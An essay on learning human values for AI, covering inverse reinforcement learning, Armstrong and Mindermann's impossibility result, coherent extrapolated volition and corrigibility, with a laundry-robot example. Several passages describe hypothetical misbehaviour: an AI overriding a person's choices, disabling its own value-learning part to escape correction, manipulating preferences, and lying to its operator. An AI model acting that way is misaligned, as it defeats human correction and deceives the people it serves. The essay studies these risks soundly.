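# Learning human values before an AI acts for people, and whether the learning method works in a new setting

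## The requirement to learn first, and the doubt about copying a method

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from evidence, such as their choices, ratings or answers to questions, instead of writing those values down for it. It is one approach to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. According to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), programming a person's preferences directly is close to impossible, and for loosely defined tasks it has worked much better to let an algorithm learn them from behaviour. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, named the difficulty "the value learning problem", and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the term.

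Value learning projects differ considerably in what they aim to learn. The post series *Value Learning* describes an ambitious version, which aims to avoid catastrophe by giving an AI the correct utility function, a complete scoring of outcomes. Most current practice is more modest. Developers collect people's judgements of a system's outputs, fit a score to those judgements and train the system to score well. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the resulting rewards generally have no explicit link to any particular human value.

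However ambitious the project is, it produces learned values, which are the AI's conclusions about what people want. It also relies on a learning method, which is the procedure and assumptions the AI used to reach those conclusions. Either the values or the method can be right in one setting and wrong in another. A thought experiment about aliens shows why this is a worry.

Donald Hobson posed a thought experiment in January 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI alignment. Aliens have complicated values that are very unlike human ones, and they do not know exactly what those values are. Their alignment research has still gone well, and they are about to switch on a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any of them, that will be friendly to them. Humans then get to see all the source code and research notes. Hobson asks how much that would help.

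Most of the answers were hopeful. One commenter expected humans to solve the technical problem fairly easily with the notes, because much of it lies in getting a superintelligence to aim at any chosen goal, and the solution to that should not depend on whose goal it is. The commenter ruled out having programmers write out the values in full because a civilisation in a hurry would not have time. Two other designs avoid that work. The AI could hold a pointer to values, a specification that names whose values count and leaves the AI to find out what they are. Or it could be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction from the people responsible for it. Humans could copy either design, since neither has the aliens' values built in. Another commenter was more guarded and thought that everything depended on what the aliens had done, though the notes would at least show which lines of research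 work.

Hobson was more interested in whether adapting the alien code would be a foolproof five-minute change or would still take MIRI ten years. The LessWrong user RHollerith, in *All of RHollerith's Comments + Replies*, answered that it depends on how the aliens specified the goal. Suppose they formalised roughly what the living members of the species that created the AI would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Then even blind copying would have "a very high probability of getting a very good outcome here on Earth". RHollerith added the condition that the AI must learn human values correctly before it starts to intervene on humans' behalf, and the aliens' way of learning may have depended on facts about their planet that do not hold on Earth.

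The hopeful half of that answer depends on what a phrase like "the species that created the AI" refers to when someone else runs the code. *Selfishness, preference falsification, and AI alignment* compares "human values" to "I", "here" and "now", words that refer to different things depending on who says them. If octopuses had become intelligent and invented computers first, their alignment researchers would be worrying about octopus values. If the phrase in the aliens' code works like "here", it refers to humans once humans build the machine, but if it works like a proper name, the copy serves the aliens. A careful reader of the code could probably find out which. The learning method is harder to check, because the aliens may never have written down the assumptions that tie it to their planet, having never seen them fail.

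### What the learner has to work out

Suppose a robot is to take over the laundry from a woman called Ruth. Ruth has a *reward function*, a rule that gives each situation and action a number for how good it is for her. Dry shirts score well, a shrunken wool jumper scores very badly, and a high electricity bill lowers the total a little. She has never written these numbers down and probably could not. Other people can see only her *policy*, the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. Hers is to hang everything on the balcony unless it rains. The *dynamics* are the chances of each next situation after an action. For example, shirts hung on the balcony in July will almost certainly be dry by evening, and a wool jumper on a hot dryer cycle will almost certainly shrink.

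The *planner* is whatever turns Ruth's reward function into her policy, including her biases and mistakes. For example, she forgets a wet load in the washing machine every few weeks, and she believes the dryer uses five times as much electricity as it does. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function from watching someone act. The robot observes Ruth's policy, works out the dynamics, and looks for the rewards that would explain what she does.

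A robot cannot infer Ruth's values from her behaviour without some view of how she plans. If it assumed she planned perfectly, it would have to conclude that she sometimes likes her washing to go musty. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives a more serious example, a person who smokes only because they falsely believe that it does their health little harm. The behaviour alone does not settle whether an AI that has learned this should help them smoke. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* shows formally that a reward function and a planner together contain strictly more information than the policy they produce, so the policy cannot reveal both. A learner can work out the reward function from the policy and the planner, but if it has only the policy, it needs assumptions from another source.

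### Why learning comes before acting

Suppose that on its first morning the robot thinks Ruth is equally likely to be in a hurry, wanting everything dry tonight, or to care most about the wool jumper in the load. Using the dryer is worth 10 to her if she is in a hurry and −20 if she cares most about the jumper. Hanging the load on the balcony is worth 4 if she is in a hurry and 10 if she cares most about the jumper. If the robot has to act at once, it should hang the load up, which is worth 7 on average, compared with −5 for the dryer. If it can find out first, it can use the dryer when she is in a hurry and the balcony when she cares most about the jumper, for an average of 10.

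The gain of 3 in this example could have been smaller, but it could not have been negative. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a short proof. Write V(π, R) for how good policy π is over time if R is the true reward function, and E for the average over the reward functions that the AI thinks possible. Then

max over π of E[V(π, R)] ≤ E[max over π of V(π, R)]

On the left, the AI commits to one policy based on its average guess about R. On the right, it learns R and then picks the best policy for it. For any R, the best policy does at least as well as the one chosen in advance, and averaging over R preserves the inequality. The proof doesn't show when the gain is small. For example, the gain is zero if Ruth owns nothing that shrinks, because the dryer is then best whatever she wants. The proof also ignores the time it takes to learn R, and Ruth may need clean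 shirts before the AI has finished learning.

The deciding reason to wait is that some actions cannot be undone. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed the same problem in land use. They showed that a decision about irreversible development, such as building on a wilderness, should count what might be learned by waiting. A society that preserves the land can still build if it later finds that nobody cares for it, but a society that builds cannot get the land back if it later finds that people treasured it. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to some irreversible action. It lists the ingredients as uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more, so delay has no such value when nothing more can be learned.

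Machine learning normally proceeds by trial and error. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe that the usual guarantees for learning algorithms assume every mistake is recoverable, which lets the algorithm try nearly everything. That would be dangerous for a surgical robot. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. An agent with no prior knowledge cannot tell which is which. Some standard performance measures miss this problem because they evaluate the agent only on how well it does from its current state. An agent that has entered Hell then counts as a success, since every action there is equally good.

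Plaut and colleagues address this by letting the agent ask for help. In their 2024 model, the agent sees a situation at each step and either acts or consults a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the payoffs multiply, so an agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at every step has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand steps. In the worst case, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could have avoided one for sure. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is fatal, they give an algorithm whose shortfall against the mentor and rate of asking both go to zero over time. The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to an agent that must also earn high reward, in an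 environment with infinitely many states and some irreversible steps.

These theorems are good evidence for asking before acting. They are weaker evidence about learning values, because the agent learns to do what the mentor does and need not understand why. They also don't guarantee better performance than the mentor's.

A capable AI with a wrong idea of someone's values can also cut itself off from correction. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an AI that can either leave a person's choices alone or replace them with its own policy. If the person is not fully rational, the best policy scores higher than their own choices on the reward function the AI attributes to them, so an AI that maximises that function takes over. It may even act on a reward function it thinks very unlikely, if the expected gain is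 high enough. The calculation does not check whether the attributed function is really the person's. In Ruth's flat, a robot that mistook her forgetfulness for a love of musty sheets would start leaving loads in the machine on purpose. It would then be observing its own habits instead of hers, and could not learn from them that it was wrong.

### Moving the learner somewhere else

The results on asking for help depend on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. It says that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, and becomes less reliable as the situations become less alike. This is reasonable to assume between Monday's washing and Tuesday's. RHollerith worries about much larger differences between situations, and it helps to separate three of them.

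A person's environment can change while their values stay the same. If Ruth moves to a damp flat with no balcony, the dynamics change, and a robot that copied her old policy would hang wet shirts in the hall and cause mould. A robot that learned her reward function might do better, depending on which one it learned. "Ruth wants dry, unshrunken clothes at low cost" and "Ruth likes to see washing on a balcony" explained her old behaviour equally well, but only the first would help the robot decide how to dry her clothes in the new flat.

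The same method can also be used to learn about a different person. Suppose the manufacturer installs a second robot with Ruth's neighbour Tomas. This robot starts with no conclusions about Ruth, but it makes the same assumption about how people choose. Many learners assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often and err at random. Ruth's forgotten loads fit that assumption tolerably well. Tomas, however, line-dries everything because he wrongly believes that dryers often catch fire. Since he makes the same mistake every time, the robot will take it for a preference.

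The alien design would face a larger jump, to another kind of mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *Humans in Funny Suits* that people can predict one another only because each configures their own brain to imitate the other's, and that they would need "scientific lifetimes" to unravel an equally complex physical system unlike their own brain. If alien engineers understand one another in the same way, they may never have written down much of what they know about reading alien behaviour. If these aliens never act absent-mindedly, for example, their learner might treat every act as a considered choice. That would work well on their planet, but in Ruth's flat the learner would mistake absent-mindedness for a choice and conclude that she likes musty sheets. RHollerith suggests that copying might fail because the design depends on facts about the alien planet, but doesn't name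 those facts or estimate how likely the failure is, and still thinks a good outcome very probable if the goal is a pointer of the right sort. How serious this worry is depends on what a learning method has to assume, and on whether anyone could notice in time that an assumption had failed.

Someone who has to build or judge such a learner must therefore first say whose values it is to learn, because until then it has no correct answer to learn. They must then state the assumptions used to infer values from behaviour, and check whether the values learned under them still hold when the environment changes. Next, the builder must decide when the AI knows enough to act without asking, and must keep it from changing the values it is supposed to learn, because a robot could make its job much easier by persuading Ruth to like creased shirts. The builder must then test the learner on new people and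 new tasks. Hobson's question comes last because the aliens' code would have to pass all these checks, and whether the answer is five minutes or ten years depends on how many it fails.

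## Saying whose values the AI is to learn

Ruth bought the laundry robot, but she is not the only person whose values it might need to learn. Her teenage son puts his shirts in the same basket and does not care about the electricity bill, and the man downstairs would like the washing machine off by ten. Someone has to decide whether their wishes count, because the robot cannot learn that by watching the flat for longer.

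The choice of whose values to learn matters much more for a very capable AI. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) expects that very small groups would control the first superintelligent systems. He argues that any system likely to gain significant control over the future must serve the interests of all humanity, and perhaps of all sapient beings. This requirement leaves open how to resolve conflicts between people, and whether children, animals, future people and past people count.

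A designer has four broad options: write the values down, name a group and have the AI find out what its members value, have the AI learn only what it needs for one task, or build an AI that accepts correction, which removes the need for a full account of anyone's values.

### Writing the values down

Everybody can read and argue about a written list before the AI starts work, but the list leaves out things that matter. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested training a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then having a more intelligent system bring about as much of it as possible. Soares points out that the best way to do this would be to build enormous numbers of animatronic dolls that set off the recogniser. Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw. His goal covers the number of happy-looking things but not their size or moral worth, so a system that maximises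 the number will choose whatever size and moral worth make that easiest. Forbidding dolls doesn't help much, since the system would move on to the next best method, such as drugging people.

A designer also cannot foresee every method a system might use. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002 that an evolutionary algorithm tasked with producing an oscillating circuit turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

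Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, makes the same complaint about lists of moral principles. If human psychology has 245 drives and a designer copies ten of them perfectly, he argues, the AI will completely disregard the other 235. He adds that a commandment makes sense only to someone who is already human and fills in what its author left unsaid. This second objection is weaker than it was in 2004, because language models learn from a great deal of human writing and can fill in much of this. But then the AI relies heavily on learned values, and the list is no longer the whole specification. An AI could also understand a rule without caring about it, just as people, Soares notes, know what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway.

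A list of moral principles also preserves its authors' mistakes. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000, and thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A list from 1800 would have held everyone to that judgment. He complains that no proposal he had seen for moral principles in AI included a way out if the principles turned out to be wrong.

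### Pointing to the values

A pointer avoids this by leaving the content open. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. The AI does not know what the envelope says, but it would think it fairly likely that the contents forbid harming people, so it would have little reason to harm anyone while it found out. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, compares this to wanting to help a friend without knowing what she needs. You act on your best guess and keep trying to learn more.

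Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a formal version, which Bostrom adapted. The agent considers many possible utility functions, U₁, U₂ and so on, and gives each a probability of being the right one. It then scores a possible world *w* by the weighted average:

Û(w) = Σ P(Uᵢ is the right function | w) × Uᵢ(w)

In the example of Ruth's wool jumper, with the same payoffs as before, if the robot thinks it 80 per cent likely that she cares most about the jumper, the average payoff is 8.8 for hanging the load up and −14 for using the dryer. If Ruth then starts packing a suitcase and the robot becomes 90 per cent sure that she is in a hurry, the averages become 4.6 and 7, and it should use the dryer.

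The probabilities change as the AI learns, but the test for being "the right function" does not. Bostrom calls this test the value criterion. Petersen stresses that learning changes the AI's beliefs about its goal but not the goal itself. So if the designer wrote "what the buyer wants" but meant "what the household wants", the robot will not discover the mistake however much it learns. Under this scheme, the designer writes down a criterion instead of the values themselves, and although the criterion is shorter, it still has to be right.

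### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the best-known attempt at a criterion for a superintelligence. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his *volition* is box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was.

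CEV applies this to all of humankind. The AI should do what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's. Thinking faster finds the better plan that an extra week's thought would have produced. For the third condition, suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he had less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so the killing is not part of his volition. The last condition is needed because people change one another, and an AI that modelled each person in isolation would miss that. The AI should also leave out any desire that a person would not want it to count, and the procedure can rewrite or replace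 itself if that is what people would want.

Yudkowsky wants the AI to learn the values of the billions of people alive when it starts. He thinks that programmers deserve no bigger vote than anyone else, and he wants to give nobody a reason to fight over the AI's starting point. He imagines cautious al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building the same machine. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless. The only advice he might take is advice that they would also have to accept from him, which rules out counting only one side's values. Yudkowsky also rejects giving wiser people more weight, because whoever defined wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy.

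Where people disagree, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) takes into account how strong and consistent their preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong and consistent preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. Stopping something should take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely for reasons we cannot understand, that is a fairly good reason to stop people destroying cheesecake but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should fail visibly and safely rather than guess.

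Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect agreement. Some disputes rest on factual errors, and hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. These are hopes more than evidence, and he accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent. He also considers a worse case, where people agree on something terrible. If only 20 per cent of people care about fairness, the other 80 per cent might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, or might vote to leave the 20 per cent out of the process. He calls this a real possibility, but he refuses to prevent it with a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality. He says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He would let the programmers refuse to run the AI, or appoint a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and can stop it but not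 alter it.

One questioner worried that a majority could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky nevertheless argues against having the AI extrapolate each person separately and give them what they want. A collective procedure can result in a decision to leave everyone alone, he replies, while an individual one could never revise its own rules about who counts and how people may affect one another. He thinks infants show the danger, because nothing in the mind of a six-month-old aims at becoming an adult human, so extrapolating the infant alone might produce something its parents would not recognise. His argument is good if the collective procedure would lead to good choices, and anyone who doubts that will prefer to have some rights written in.

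Counting only humans at the start is also risky for nonhumans. Chimpanzees, for example, get a say only if the extrapolated majority gives them one. Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, was once fairly confident that extrapolated human values would include concern for all sentient beings, but no longer knows what to think. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. CEV can address the case of a sadist who wishes he were kinder, but it is less useful for one who is happy as he is.

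Yudkowsky does not explain how to build any of this. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on Arbital, a website that explains alignment ideas, recommends CEV only to builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

CEV is an extreme case of ambitious value learning. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah (2018) defines this as an AI learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximising it. The function has to capture what people care about well enough for the AI to achieve it better than they could, whereas imitating people would at best match them.

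Shah offers this only as a way to define good behaviour, and he assumes unlimited computing power and data. The data can include what a person would do in any simulated environment, with false memories of how they got there. These assumptions set aside the dangers that the AI acts before it has finished learning and that the learned function stops being valid in new conditions.

The definition still leaves unclear whose values the AI should learn. A commenter objected that someone with different life experiences is a different person with different values, so the simulations would not all be about the same person. Shah suggested keeping the person's real memories and starting every simulation from the present. If people's values are still undetermined even from that starting point, he said, every approach that looks for one true utility function is in trouble. In Ruth's case, the designer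 must choose a date as well as a person, because her views on wool may differ at 30 and at 60.

Narrow value learning avoids most of this. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, contrasts it with ambitious value learning in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious value learner learns its user's preferences about the very long term, and could keep pursuing them if the user died tomorrow. A narrow value learner learns, for example, that the user is trying to make an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without causing new ones. It corrects mistakes the user would recognise as mistakes, but it does not adopt wildly different plans just because it thinks it knows what the user really wants.

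Christiano thinks the narrow approach is more tractable, because the ambitious one needs answers to questions on which people are uncertain and inconsistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. His main worry about the narrow approach is that a clever enough machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use those plans. He replies that pursuing some narrow goals could still achieve a lot. For example, people want to remain in effective control of their AI systems, gain resources and understand the world better. An AI could learn these goals and pursue them as cleverly as it could, asking its users whenever something new came up. It might also learn enough to remove errors from people's deliberation without knowing what they would conclude.

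Soares is less hopeful that small tasks need only a little value learning. A superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on, and it would need detailed knowledge of what people value to avoid this. The disagreement matters most for systems that act on a large scale without asking. A laundry robot that checks with Ruth can manage with very little value learning, although it still has to know whether it should avoid inconveniencing the man downstairs.

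### Accepting correction

The remaining option is to plan for getting the values wrong. Taylor et al. (2016) distinguish research that makes it easier to specify the intended goals from research on systems that avoid large side effects and bad incentives even when the goals are imperfect. Research on AI that accepts correction is of the second kind. Such an AI has a great advantage, because people can start using it without first settling disputed questions such as those in population ethics.

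It is hard to build a system that will keep learning values. Suppose a system rates a world full of happy-looking dolls very highly and can predict that more training data would lower that rating. Soares points out that it might then remove the part of itself that learns, because doing so leads to a better world by its current ratings. In 2015 he knew of no complete proposal for preventing this.

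Relying on correction also requires deciding whose corrections count. If only the operators' do, an AI that accepts correction perfectly gives its power to the small group that Soares worries about. The person giving orders may also be wrong about what they are asking for. Yudkowsky describes a genie that tries to explain why Fred's wish is dangerous, but grants it once Fred tells the genie to stop arguing and follow orders. He sees little moral difference between killing someone that way and shooting them. Still, correction lets people change their minds about the other options later, which is a strong reason to start with it, since few builders could claim the confidence that CEV requires.

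### Defining human values by evolution

Telling an AI to learn "human values" requires some account of what those are. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a LessWrong post from late 2025, proposes basing that account on biology. The post presents coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as too vague, because nobody knows whether the extrapolation converges or whether it could converge on more than one result. It also repeats a common report that Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost as soon as he published it. His retraction in the 2004 text was narrower. He had confused CEV as a first procedure, for asking what should come next, with CEV as a permanent way of running the world, and he decided that his rules for weighing disagreement belonged mainly to the second, though he added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

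Under the evolutionary proposal, human values are the preferences about outcomes that humans have evolved. Some concern the individual and their family, and others, such as a sense of fairness, are compromises that let people live in groups. On this view, an AI is a tool, like a beaver's dam, so it should serve its makers. Beavers build for their families, but humans are social animals with a sense of fairness, so their tools should serve every human equally, and to some extent their dogs and cats. The AI itself gets no moral weight, because it did not evolve to have interests of its own.

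The definition leaves some questions open. Evolved intuitions clearly rank some outcomes, with killing everyone near the bottom, but they don't rank many others, so many utility functions are compatible with them. The theory also predicts when people's values will mislead them, as with the taste for sugar, which was useful on the savannah but now contributes to diabetes.

One commenter objected that human values conflict, as politics shows, and that they include a drive for dominance nobody should want in an AI. The author replied that the definition covers only the values that the great majority share. The commenter also argued that evolution favours loyalty to one's own tribe, and that concern for all humans came late and is far from universal. The author answered that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. This is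 sensible, but it relies on reasoning about modern conditions, not on an evolved preference, so the definition alone doesn't determine whose values count.

Another commenter thought the proposal continued CEV rather than replacing it, and the author largely agreed. To deal with the taste for sugar, the post itself relies on what people would want if they knew more. The author also concedes that much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible but untested stories. The proposal mainly gives researchers a place to start looking. It does less to explain whose values should take priority, or why the fact that a value evolved is a reason to satisfy it.

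### One pointer, word by word

RHollerith suggested that the alien code in Hobson's thought experiment be, roughly, a pointer to the values that the living members of the species that created the AI would have if they knew more and had thought for longer. Some of these words carry over to a new setting much better than others.

"Created" is clear as long as one species does all the work. If humans run code that aliens designed, both species could be said to have created the AI. If an earlier AI wrote most of the code, the new AI's creator may not be a species at all. "The species that switched this machine on" is clumsier but less ambiguous.

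Using "species" to say whose values the AI should learn works well on Earth today, where humans' nearest relatives are chimpanzees and nobody confuses the two. If people could copy their minds into computers, someone would have to decide whether the copies count as human. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* counts them as human, but if every copy had full weight, people could multiply their influence by copying themselves, so it suggests making copies expensive or having them share one person's weight. On another planet, two species might live as a single society, and pointing to one species would exclude the other.

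If an AI is to learn the values of living people, its designer has to say when a person must be alive to count. If the AI fixes the list of people when it starts, the interests of people born a century later count only as far as their ancestors cared about them. If it keeps updating the list, it can affect whose values count by affecting who is born. Infants and people with advanced dementia are plainly alive, but it is much less clear what they would want if they knew more. A designer can foresee these problems and give the AI some instruction about each.

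"Values" is harder because it stands for a procedure. Soares describes an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The AI could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon them, report that they are safe and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. An operator who believes the lie will be happier than one whose friend was saved. "Values" must therefore refer to what the operator wants to be true, and the AI has to find that in its own model of the world, which may change. Soares imagines programmers who give an AI a goal involving diamond, which they define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. When the AI moves to a theory of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find any carbon atoms and so lose track of its goal. The same could happen to "the operator" once the AI models that person as a cloud of particles.

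The phrase "if they knew more and had thought for longer" is the least stable part. A person who hears one good moral argument may end up with different goals from someone who hears another. Soares warns that a powerful search for arguments that leave people settled in their views might find ones that cause psychotic breakdowns or religious conversions. Asking people which arguments are valid would not help, because they would also approve a bad argument if it were persuasive enough. How much this matters depends on the kind of mind. If the aliens inherit their moral views and never change them through argument, their engineers could have put almost no safeguards on this step and never seen it go wrong. Human engineers who copied the pointer word for word would be using it on people who do change their minds.

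## Choosing the assumptions that turn behaviour into values

After a designer chooses whose values the AI should learn, the AI still has to infer what those people want from what they do. Ruth's behaviour depends on both her reward function and her planner, but the robot sees only the behaviour. Inferring her reward function from it is like trying to work out one of two numbers when you know only that their product is 12.

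Watching a person for longer does not help. In what Christiano calls the easy goal inference problem, an AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find only a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He thinks this problem remains wide open, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy universe. To do better than the person, the AI must ignore some entries in the table, and its model of the person's mistakes determines which ones. Developers normally prefer the more accurate of two models, but the most accurate model of Ruth would predict that she forgets a wet load every few weeks, without identifying this as a mistake.

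Christiano accepts that a simple error model is good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act nearly rationally. He doubts it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that an AI can't infer a person's values from behaviour without extra assumptions. They describe a person as a pair (p, R) of planner and reward function, which yields the policy π = p(R). In their setup, the AI knows π and the environment perfectly and must find the right pair among all those that yield π.

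Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner maps R to π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. The person's behaviour therefore does not rule out any reward function.

Three of the pairs that fit are degenerate, meaning that they reproduce the behaviour perfectly and explain nothing:

- The *indifferent* planner returns π for any reward function, and its partner is a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account, Ruth wants nothing and does her washing by reflex.
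- The *greedy* planner takes whichever action pays most at that moment. Its partner gives 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else. On this account, Ruth is perfectly rational and wants the musty loads.
- The *anti-greedy* planner takes whichever action pays least, and its partner gives −1 to whatever the person does. On this account, Ruth hates everything she does and never fails to choose it.

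This would matter less if some cautious policy did tolerably well on every reward function. Write V(π, R) for how good a policy is by the reward function R, and define its *regret* as the amount by which it falls short of the best policy:

Reg(π, R) = max over π′ of V(π′, R) − V(π, R)

Whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible:

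max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

To see why, take any R and its reverse, −R. The regrets of π under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for R, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. Suppose one way of drying a jumper is worth 1 to Ruth and the other −1, and the robot cannot tell which is which. If it picks one, it risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 whichever she prefers, and no other strategy can guarantee a lower average.

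### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and they generally choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation does not work for values. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

A short program can recover the policy π from any planner and reward function that fit it, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. The degenerate pairs are about as simple as π, since each needs only π and a few lines of code. A sensible pair also needs a great deal of information about where the person goes wrong. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger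 for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to record the size of that effect for each product and person. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the degenerate pairs.

Selecting for short explanations also fails to rule out the opposite of the truth. If a planner p and a reward function R together fit a person's behaviour, then so do −p and −R, where −p is the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. The two minus signs cancel, and they add almost nothing to the length of the program. A learner that selects for short explanations therefore has no reason to prefer "Ruth wants dry clothes and usually gets them" to "Ruth wants wet clothes and usually fails".

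The argument's weak point is that Armstrong and Mindermann could only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They also rely on a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair is a single character. In the reviews published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer thought the assumption about complexity was too strong but found the authors' reply convincing. The reviewer also noted that the regret bound closely followed an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals, and that the result on simplicity was the new contribution. The problem of the reversed pair does not depend on the conjecture, and it is serious on its own because the learner cannot tell a person's values from their opposite.

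People have suggested fixes, such as counting the program's running time as well as its length, or requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs, with small changes, still work under the first fix. The second rules out all three pairs, but a pair that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy one in the other half could still meet the requirement, because its complexity would be split between the planner and the reward function.

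Observing the person in more environments does not help either, although it does resolve some other ambiguities in IRL. The policy π already covers every situation the person could be in. If Ruth moves to a flat without a balcony, the robot sees new behaviour, but the degenerate and reversed pairs fit it just as well.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about this result, compares it with a theory on which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The post concedes that no observation could distinguish the two theories, but engineers could use either. Observing a person also can't change the relative probability of two explanations that predict the same behaviour, but an AI might do very different things depending on which one it acted on. A commenter gives the example of an AI helping someone who drinks a lot of coffee. It might conclude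 that the coffee is a mistake and help them cut down. It might also conclude that they are making a mistake by not taking heroin, since they would want more of it once they had tried it.

### A learner built for polite aliens

Suppose the aliens in Hobson's thought experiment usually refuse things they want, to be polite. They refuse a thing with probability 0.8 if they want it and 0.2 if they do not. Their engineers program the learner to assume this habit, and humans copy the code.

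On Earth, the learner starts with even odds that Ruth wants a steam iron. It offers her one three times, and she refuses each time. The learner assumes that people refuse with probability 0.8 if they want a thing and 0.2 if they do not, so by Bayes' rule each refusal multiplies the odds that she wants the iron by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. After three refusals the odds are 64 to 1, and the learner is 0.985 sure that she wants it. If humans have the opposite habit, and refuse with probability 0.2 if they want a thing and 0.8 if they do not, each refusal should have divided the odds by 4, and the correct probability is 0.015.

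| Refusals in a row | Alien learner's probability that Ruth wants the iron | Right probability for a human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

More data makes the error worse, and occasional acceptances do not correct it. A human who does not want an iron will accept about two offers in ten, which still leaves the learner with odds of 4,096 to 1 in favour of the wrong conclusion.

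The learner's predictions would not reveal a mistake about Ruth's preferences, because it expects her to refuse about 80 per cent of the time, and she does. In a post on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans make the general point that machine learning is good at predicting what it can observe, but this does not ensure that it is right about things it cannot observe, such as preferences.

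More cautious engineers might have given the human habit a 10 per cent probability. After three refusals, their learner would give a probability of 0.89 that Ruth wants the iron, and however often she refused, that figure would never rise above 0.9. This is much better than near-certainty, but 0.9 is just the probability the engineers first gave to alien manners. "She wants it and has alien manners" and "she does not want it and has human manners" predict the same refusals, so the offers cannot change their relative probabilities.

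### Assumptions that people share

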